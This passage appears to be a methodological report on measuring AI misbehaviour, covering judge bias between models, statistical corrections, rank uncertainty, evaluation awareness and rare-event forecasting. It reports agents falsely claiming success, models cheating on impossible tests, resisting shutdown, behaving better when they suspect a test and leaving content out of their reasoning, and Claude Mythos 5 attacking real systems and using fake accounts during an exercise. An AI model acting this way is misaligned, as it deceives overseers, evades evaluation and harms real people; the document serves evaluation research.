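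When a behaviour is rare, a small difference in a judge's specificity between two models is enough to make the comparison misleading. Suppose both models misbehave in 1% of transcripts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% on both but a specificity of 99% on the first and 98% on the second. Correcting both measured rates with the first model's calibration gives estimates of 1% and about 2.3%.

### Why a judge errs more on some models

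A judge can be more accurate on some models' transcripts than on others', even when it isn't told which model produced them. Models differ in how long they work, how many tools they use and how they fail, and any of these can affect the judge's accuracy.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 transcripts of web agents doing tasks such as shopping or updating work schedules, with expert labels for whether each agent succeeded. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an analysis that compared three judges with these labels. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of transcripts, but 18% to 48% in the third that were long or had reached a limit. Correcting each agent's success rate with the judges' error rates on the other agents gave results between 19 percentage points too low and 10 too high. Ameur and colleagues caution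 that length alone may not be the cause.

Lù and colleagues also published success rates as judged by the experts and by GPT-4o. The table shows these rates for two sets of tasks, WebArena (copies of everyday websites) and WorkArena++ (office software).

| Agent | WebArena, experts | WebArena, judge | WorkArena++, experts | WorkArena++, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
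| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 18.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 9.2% | 5.8% |

On both sets, the judge gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher rate than GPT-4o, while the experts gave it a lower one. The judge's gap on WebArena was only 2.6 points, but its rate was 19 points above the experts' for Qwen and 8 points above for GPT-4o. The choice of tasks can't explain this difference, because the judge and the experts read the same transcripts. Favouritism can't explain it either, because the difference favoured Qwen over GPT-4o, the judge's own model.

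One likely cause is that the judge believed agents' accounts of their own work. In one transcript, Qwen opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. An agent that describes its failures as successes more often will get more undeserved credit. In a test for false claims of finished work, such a judge would miss more cases from more convincing models.

A comparison can still be unfair when a program replaces the judge. The benchmarks' own automatic checks also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o on both sets. They detected only 56% of the successes, partly because they required exact wording. One check accepted only the answer "Acadia National Park" and would reject a full sentence containing it, which penalises models that answer in sentences.

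Judges may also favour models related to them, as the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges seemed to in the ASSERT audit. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked medical answers from their own model family more favourably than a panel of outside judges did. Hiding who had written an answer changed this bias by only about 8%, so it gives little protection. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong favouritism, and its comparisons between models changed little when the judge changed. An evaluator can't assume either result will hold for a new test.

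### Two tests of a shared correction

Ameur and colleagues tested the shared correction and random human labelling on the same four partly simulated agents. They gave the correction the best possible calibration, with no sampling error in s₀ and c₀. In 250 runs, the correction never ranked all four agents correctly. One agent's estimate was off by 24.5 points on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. Random human labelling of each agent's own transcripts usually gave the right ranking.

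The score of 0 out of 250 comes from a set-up in which Ameur and colleagues chose how the agents and the judge's errors differed, so it doesn't mean that shared corrections nearly always fail. Repeating the same set-up 250 times mainly rules out bad luck. Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

Fiedler gives an example with two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key showed the models' true accuracies and the judges' errors. For the shared correction, Fiedler calibrated each judge only on Qwen's answers, as a company might if it had labels for an old model and wanted to assess a new one.

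In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows the estimated gap, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
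| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction made the better model appear much worse, with high confidence. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the corrected gap of −33. Both judges accepted the same share of Gemma's correct answers, so perhaps Gemma's written reasoning was often too incomplete to imply the answer, even when the answer was right. In that case, the judges' rejections would be more reasonable, but the comparison of accuracies would still be wrong.

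Calibrating separately on each model removed the confident mistake, but Rogan and Gladen's formula then gave intervals too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when J is this low, and it gave nearly the same answer with both judges, so the overstatement probably came from an unlucky set of labelled questions.

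The results on the mathematics questions may be more worrying, because the judges looked acceptable there. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the difference in J between the models was not statistically significant for either judge. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero. A developer looking for a small improvement between versions would face much the same problem.

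A comparison based on raw verdicts can also be right by accident. In law, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by about the same amount, so its estimated gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. The other judge's errors didn't cancel, and its estimated gap was −4.0 points.

In Fiedler's simulations, applying the same correction to both models could be worse than not correcting at all. The true gap between the models was five points, and J was 0.3 on one of them. As J on the other rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the shared correction became more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ intervals, computed with labels from each model, still contained the true gap close to 95% of the time.

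These are small models, and judging biology reasoning without the final answer is hard. A good judge of blatant cheating might have a much higher J and more similar errors across models, but most evaluators don't know whether their judge does.

### Why other orderings look stable

In Bloom's tests, Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself the least of the models tested under nearly every setting, and OpenAI's simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes. Neither result contradicts Ameur and colleagues or Fiedler, because neither came from comparing the ordering with the true one.

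Gupta and colleagues used the same judge model throughout, so any leniency towards Sonnet 4.5 would appear in every setting. They also told the evaluator which model it was testing, because it couldn't otherwise recognise self-preference. This meant any favouritism could easily affect the scores. The match with Anthropic's earlier test is better evidence that the ranking is real.

Williams and colleagues used the same judge for both the forecast and the outcome, so they could have correctly predicted a rise even if it consisted only of false alarms.

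Testing a ranking with random errors has a similar limit. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly altered the judge's verdicts in 1,000 simulations, and their ranking of models changed little. Random errors mostly average out over a large test, but the paper acknowledges that an error affecting one model more than another does not.

Some comparisons between models can still be trusted, because the judge's errors would have to differ implausibly between the models to produce them. One is Bloom's finding that Opus 4.1 resists shutdown more than Opus 4.5. If the true rates were equal, the judge's sensitivity or false alarm rate would have to differ by at least 75 percentage points between the two models. The largest drop in sensitivity between short and long web transcripts was 66 points. The rise in lying about tools that OpenAI measured between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is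 less secure, because an increase of 0.14 percentage points in the false alarm rate would account for all of it.

Training that targets a behaviour can also change how visible it is. This can distort comparisons between two versions of one model, which seem safer than comparisons between two companies' models because versions often write alike. Suppose training cuts the true rate from 10% to 8% but also stops the model mentioning the misbehaviour in its reasoning, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. The judge now catches real cases in 4% of transcripts instead of 8%, and the developer reports that the behaviour has halved when it has fallen by a fifth.

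The size of a change can be wrong even when its direction is right. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge's scores with one person's on 20 pairs of programs, each with a raw and an improved version. Both usually preferred the improved version, and their scores correlated at 0.77, but the judge's gap between versions was 2.8 times as large as the person's. With only one human rater, it is unclear which gap was closer to the truth.

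Comparisons between models can show false differences even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons that used raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is likely because a judge with little random error produces narrow intervals, so a small bias towards one model can look significant.

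### Labels from every model

The most reliable remedy is to label some transcripts from each model. In the worked example, the judge's J is 0.35 on model A, and using that figure instead of 0.75 gives A's correct rate of 10%. Twenty-five real cases from A would be enough to notice the problem, because a sensitivity of 40% would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, well short of 80%. Finding those cases would mean labelling about 250 randomly chosen transcripts, or far more for a rarer behaviour.

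Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before using a shared correction. Sensitivity and specificity need reporting too, because a shared correction can be badly wrong even when J is equal. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on one model, and a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% on another. J is 0.7 for both, but if the second model's true rate is 5%, correcting its results with the first model's calibration gives an estimate of 19%.

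An evaluator could instead estimate the judge's errors for each type of transcript and reuse those estimates for any model. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 types, defined by length, kind of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's transcripts belonged to types with enough labels to estimate the judge's errors, and the agent's estimated success rate was off by an average of 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, it was still off by 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's transcripts reduced the average error to about 2 points. They don't report how many labels that 12% came to, so we can't directly compare how much labelling the two methods need.

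If nobody can label some type of transcript, the evaluator can report the range of possible rates. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, a fifth of an agent's transcripts were of a type with no usable calibration. Successes in the other four-fifths made up 44.5% of all its transcripts. Its overall success rate was therefore between 44.5%, if every transcript in the uncalibrated fifth was a failure, and 64.5%, if every one was a success. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates from short transcripts to all the transcripts gave an estimate of 43.1%, below the possible range.

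### Ranges of ranks

A table that lists models from best to worst implies that every position is certain. A rank set instead gives each model all the positions consistent with the evidence. Here, one model is clearly better than another if the whole interval for its rate of misbehaviour lies below the other's. If rank 1 is the lowest rate among K models, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is K minus the number that are clearly worse.

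| Model | Interval for the corrected rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0% to 2% | 1–2 |
| Q | 1% to 5% | 1–3 |
| R | 3% to 8% | 2–3 |
| S | 10% to 16% | 4 |

S is certainly the worst and R can't be the best, but P and Q could be in either order. Each interval has to be wider than an ordinary 95% interval so that all four contain the true rates at once 95% of the time. Ameur and colleagues tested such sets of possible ranks in 1,000 simulations where the centres of the intervals were off by 2.5 points. The sets contained every model's true rank in every simulation, while ranking the models by the centres never gave the correct order.

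Testing each pair of models directly on the same scenarios can distinguish models whose separate intervals overlap. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds rank intervals this way, counting only the differences that remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, similarly puts models in the same band when the data can't distinguish them. It can also use human labels to correct the comparisons. One demonstration used 25 labels, and the software doesn't report a result with fewer than 15.

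Repeated runs of one scenario shouldn't count as independent evidence. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, while grouping them by project reduced this to 3.5%. A misbehaviour test that runs each of 25 scenarios hundreds of times has the same problem if the runs are treated as independent.

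People also tend to recheck public leaderboards when new results arrive. In a simulation with six equally accurate models, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found that ordinary rank sets, checked 200 times, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, although their nominal error rate was 5%. The paper describes wider sets that remain valid however often people check.

These methods don't help if the intervals come from raw verdicts. With 100,000 transcripts from each model in the first example, A's flagged rate would be 8.5% and B's 9.5%, each with a margin of error under 0.2 percentage points. The rank sets would put A first and B second, although A misbehaves more often.

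## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

Careful human labels for each model would rank A and B correctly, but only for their behaviour in tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it interprets the situation as fiction in which nobody gets hurt.

### What a measured rate leaves open

If the model suspects a test in a share w of the transcripts, the measured rate is a mixture of two rates:

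m = w · r(aware) + (1 − w) · r(unaware)

A company deciding whether to use the model mostly cares about r(unaware), because models seldom mistake ordinary conversations for tests. Suppose an evaluator labels every transcript correctly and finds the behaviour in 3% of them, and the model suspected a test in 96%. Then r(unaware) could be anywhere from zero, if the model misbehaves only when it suspects a test, to 75%, if all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4% of transcripts (3% / 4%).

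| Share of transcripts in which the model suspects a test | Possible unaware rate if the measured rate is 3% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% to 3.3% |
| 50% | 0% to 6% |
| 90% | 0% to 30% |
| 96% | 0% to 75% |
| 97% or more | 0% to 100% |

So awareness adds limited error to the estimate until it affects most of the transcripts, which has already happened with at least one model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that briefly considers it and then treats the task as real may behave much as an unaware model would. The share to use in the formula could therefore be well below 96%, but nobody knows by how much.

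An evaluator who knew which transcripts were suspicious could calculate the aware and unaware rates separately. With 1,000 transcripts and w at 96%, the unaware rate would be based on only 40. Those 40 would probably come from the milder scenarios, since extreme ones arouse more suspicion.

### Awareness that models don't mention

Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having a judge search its written reasoning for remarks about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a lower bound and cites AISI's tests of two Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted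 only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had dropped by almost four-fifths.

Asking a model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested may overstate awareness, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. For Opus 4.6 this uncertainty is tolerable. If a behaviour's measured rate were 3%, its rate when the model is unaware of being tested could be at most 3.1% using the lower of the two awareness figures, or 5.5% using the higher one.

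How often a model mentions that it may be in a test also depends on its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The model hardly ever mentioned tests after its initial training on text. Such remarks became much more common after training on example answers, rarer after training on preferences between answers, and more common again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Two models may therefore differ in how often they mention tests because of their training rather than their ability to recognise tests.

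Developers of closed models often show outside evaluators only a summary of the reasoning, and *Value Leakage* (2026) warns that the summary may omit such remarks. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

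Researchers want to detect from a model's internal activity when it silently recognises a test, but they need labelled examples to check their methods. Donnelly and colleagues made some by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers, while a judge found remarks about test questions in only 17.0% of its reasoning.

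The researchers tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, including ten linear probes, which are simple classifiers. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear, but some of these apparent failures may have occurred because the sign was an unreliable label. In a set of scenarios about misconduct by AI agents, the original Qwen model remarked on the purpose of the evaluation in 13.5% of cases, while the retrained model added the sign in only 0.2%. Either the training had changed what the model recognised, or the sign was absent in most cases where the model suspected a test.

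Anthropic already uses internal readouts in its safety assessments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the accompanying document gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap because readers can't tell in which direction to adjust the published rates.

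### Why dropping suspicious transcripts isn't enough

Some evaluators discard transcripts in which the model says it suspects a test, and Bloom has a filter for this. But the filter can't remove transcripts in which the model is suspicious and doesn't say so. Suppose a model suspects a test in 600 of 1,000 transcripts and says so in 100. It misbehaves in 2% of those 600 transcripts and 20% of the other 400.

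| Transcripts counted | Number | Misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| After dropping spoken suspicion | 900 | 90 | 10.0% |
| Only those with no suspicion | 400 | 80 | 20.0% |

Awareness has cut the rate by more than half, but the rate barely changes when the evaluator applies the filter, and 500 suspicious transcripts remain. The evaluator could therefore mistake the small change for evidence that awareness doesn't matter.

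*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares how models' reasoning treats a cue about someone's preferences when the cue arrives in the user's message and when it arrives through a tool. Dropping the transcripts with flagged awareness removed 2.7% of the user-message group and 0.9% of the tool group, and no model's gap between the groups shrank by more than 0.002. The paper reasonably concludes that flagged awareness doesn't explain the gap, and adds that judge errors and selection effects remain possible. But removing 2.7% of transcripts can't change a rate by more than about 2.8 percentage points, so the check could not have revealed a large effect of silent awareness.

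Dropping scenarios that the model suspects are tests can shift the measured rate in the wrong direction. The most extreme scenarios tend to look most like tests and to give the model the strongest incentive to misbehave. Dropping them may lower the rate, even if the model would have misbehaved more in them had it believed they were real.

### How tests compare with real conversations

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements about being in an alignment test, and another looked for any reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader would score the answer. The team applied all three measures to real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and a range of existing tests.

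| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Spoken awareness | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The replayed conversations are close to the real ones on every measure, while the alignment tests are far from them. Williams and colleagues also found that the model's awareness appeared to affect its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replays.

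The figures near 100% measure what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, not what it recognised while working. Its classifications seemed to depend largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5.38% figure for real conversations included people informally testing the model and students asking for help with assignments, which do look like tests.

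The comparison also favoured replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, the new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the replies don't sound like its own. Still, the gap between 0.007% and 26.80% is so large that replay would probably keep most of its advantage.

### More realistic tests

Replay can't cover situations that users haven't created, so evaluators who need those situations have tried to make invented scenarios more convincing. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target model sees it and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Researchers also rewrote many of the seed instructions, adding specific names and background and making the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. Spoken awareness of being tested fell in Claude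 models by a median of 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 47.3% with both.

Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. If the changes had reduced awareness and done nothing else, this would suggest that awareness has little effect. Two measurements would then even be enough to estimate the unaware rate:

r(unaware) = m₂ + w₂(m₂ − m₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

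Suppose greater realism reduces awareness from 60% to 30% and the measured rate rises from 3% to 3.5%. The formula gives a rate of 4% when the model is unaware of the test. If the model's output reveals only a third of the awareness at both levels of realism, observed awareness falls from 20% to 10% and the formula still gives 4%.

But Anthropic's researchers adjusted their scenarios to reduce spoken awareness, and they have no concrete evidence yet of the effect on silent awareness. If actual awareness in the example had fallen only from 60% to 50%, the true unaware rate would be 6%, not 4%. Several models also took less unprompted initiative in the new version, and when researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the better-hidden opportunities. Such misses lower the measured rate and could hide a rise caused by reduced awareness.

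In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge an audit transcript beside a real one and asked it to pick out the audit. This measure doesn't depend on what the target model says. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. The researchers gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which it would otherwise have had to invent. In five scenarios where the target model had to fix code to pass an impossible test, this raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

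Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating on the impossible tests didn't change significantly. Sonnet 3.7, a model known for reward hacking, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide. Each condition had 50 audits, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Kissane and colleagues add that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. At a win rate of 32.8%, the judge still identified the audit about two-thirds of the time.

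Using real resources helped much less in a scenario where the target model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with the real resources alone, rose to 15.0% when the researchers only rewrote the scenario, and reached 19.3% with both changes. The shutdown situation itself makes the scenario look like a test, and an evaluator who removed it would be measuring something else. Real conversations can also look like tests. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, found real but harmful WildChat conversations less believable than ordinary ones, and Claude models remarked on being tested in about 1% of cases when they received such requests.

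More natural wording doesn't solve this. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion study on sycophancy, describes giving the auditor a tool that writes messages in the style of real WildChat users. The win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate for whole transcripts didn't improve. With the tool, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still cited the harmful subject matter and the tidy way the conversations developed. It rarely cited a tidy storyline when it mistook a real conversation for a test, so the storyline is a promising thing to fix.

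Later in 2026, researchers had the auditor revise each message using the target model's criticism, and let the target model choose the most realistic draft. The realism win rate tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and spoken awareness of being tested fell by about half. Worrying behaviour became slightly more common in the two Claude models and slightly less common in GPT-5.5. For coding tasks, the researchers placed the target model inside real agent software such as Claude Code, which made the audits more realistic but hardly changed awareness or behaviour. The realism win rates were still below 50%.

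Claude and GPT-5.5 showed opposite results, but the revised audits also tended to be more gradual and less blatant. As the researchers suspect, the Claude models may have given in to the slower, subtler pressure from the simulated user without any change in how they treat tests.

### Telling the model that it is in a test

A cleaner experiment changes only what the model is told about the task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to the top of a task designed to tempt agents into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

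If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, its rate when unaware of a test must be higher than 34%. For example, if it was aware in half of those runs and its rate when aware is 7%, its rate when unaware would be 61%. But the line may also have worked as a hint about what the evaluator wanted. In Kouremetis's tests, an explicit rule against cheating reduced cheating by about as much, which could happen without any model hiding anything.

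Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's collection of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a flaw that agents could exploit, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that's right, a ranking based only on the tempting tasks would make Fable 5.2 look much more honest than it is. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the one-line experiment covers only one environment.

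*Value Leakage* reports a similar effect for models' tendency to let their own values slant their answers. Explicitly telling models that they were being evaluated reduced this bias in almost all of them. The bias fell nearly to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed direction in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper argues that silent awareness of being tested was therefore unlikely to have caused the original bias, since telling a model what it already believed would have little effect.

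Experiments on open models have produced less consistent results. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Aranguri and Bloom found that Kimi K2.5's remarks about being tested made it refuse more requests in a safety test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such remarks into models' reasoning and found only limited effects on behaviour. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning tests.

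These findings may be easier to reconcile than they look. If a model has already recognised a test, adding a remark about the test to its reasoning may change little besides the text. Deckenbach's result suggests that what a model has learned about evaluations can affect its behaviour without appearing in the text. The effect of awareness can also vary between models in both size and direction, as Abdelnabi and Salem found in work cited by Donnelly and colleagues, when they altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of tests.

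### Misbehaviour that the test provokes

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that some models misbehave when they suspect a test because that seems to be what the researchers are looking for. The discussion so far has assumed that such models have reason to behave well. If the proposal is right, a high rate of resisting shutdown may show mainly that the model recognises the kind of scenario it is in and acts as the scenario seems to call for.

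Baek and colleagues told models that they were talking with real users, then asked whether the interaction was an evaluation. The models still answered yes in 15% to 55% of cases. Prompts in the style of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the figure by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary prompts. The researchers argue that a model hiding bad intentions should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so if a model misbehaves while it suspects one, there must be another explanation.

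One step in that argument is weak because the suspicion figures come from programming questions, while the misbehaviour they are meant to explain comes from a different dataset. Nobody has shown that the models were suspicious in the conversations where they misbehaved. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that a scheming model might not act on its suspicions if it considered the clues unreliable. In a separate experiment, they examined the internal activity of the open model GPT-OSS-20B and found that activity related to ratings differed more between monitored and unmonitored conversations than activity related to getting caught did. This fits their explanation, but they conclude only that current methods can't distinguish a wish to please from scheming.

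GPT-5.5 behaved slightly better in more realistic audits, which is weak evidence that tests can provoke misbehaviour. The drops in Fable 5.2's cheating and Opus 4.7's bias are stronger evidence that awareness can hide misbehaviour, because the task stayed the same and the changes were large. Neither effect is visible in Fable 5.1 or Sonnet 4.5. It would therefore be unsafe to take a correction for awareness estimated on one model and apply it to another, even the next version in the same series.

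Even if a model misbehaves only because it thinks a situation is fake, the behaviour can be dangerous. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

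Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who discarded those runs as artificial would have missed the pattern that caused harm outside the test.

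Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could test this by convincing the newer models that the situation is real and seeing whether they still behave well, but Baek and colleagues found that telling a model it is in real use often fails to convince it.

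## What can be said about behaviours too rare to appear in a test?

Some behaviours matter even if they happen once in a million conversations, such as an agent wiping a company's backups or a chatbot giving a user working instructions for a weapon. A test will usually produce no cases of such a behaviour, however realistic its scenarios and careful its labels. A count of zero rules out high rates, but deployment is so much larger than any test that the rates not ruled out can still mean many cases.

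### What a clean test rules out

If the behaviour occurs in a share p of transcripts, the chance that n independent transcripts contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table gives the bound for several test sizes and what it would mean for a model that has a million conversations a day.

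| Clean transcripts | Highest rate compatible with them | Cases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 15 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

In the last row, the model would produce one case a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. A million conversations a day is a modest figure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

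The bound also holds only if the judge detects every case. If it detects a fraction s of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), so missing half the cases doubles it. The transcripts have to be independent as well. Suppose an evaluator runs 25 scenarios 400 times each and finds no cases in the 10,000 transcripts. The average rate across those scenarios is probably below 0.03%. But even if the scenarios were chosen at random, the result is compatible with a model that regularly misbehaves in up to 11% of all such scenarios.

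Rare behaviour can be spread unevenly across transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic therefore widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, largely from testing and training, and found no other case as serious.

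Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. Neither figure estimates a rate for ordinary users, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. The model's instructions in those tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by looking for transcripts in which the model could have reached the internet. A random sample of 300,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a one in 400 chance of including any of them.

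### Forecasting from near misses

If a model refuses a dangerous request once, the transcript doesn't show whether its chance of complying was one in a hundred or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast what will happen when the model receives far more queries than the test contained.

They first estimate each test query's own probability p of producing the behaviour, which is P(behaviour | x) in the formula for prevalence. Then they convert it to a score:

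ψ = −log(−log p)

The score has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line, aψ + b, to the ten highest scores in the test. For the score that only one query in n exceeds, the share is 1/n, so

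log(1/n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

and converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The paper prints log n − b in the solution for ψ, apparently a sign slip.

Suppose the top one-in-100 query produces the behaviour with probability 0.001 and the top one-in-1,000 query produces it with probability 0.01. These two points determine a line with slope a ≈ −5.68 and intercept b ≈ −15.58.

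| Query | ψ | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Top one in 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| Top one in 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| Top one in 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| Top one in 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score. The probability must rise by a smaller factor each time, because two more tenfold jumps would have taken it to 1. With the sign as printed, the formula would give the top one-in-100 query a probability of 97% instead of 0.1%.

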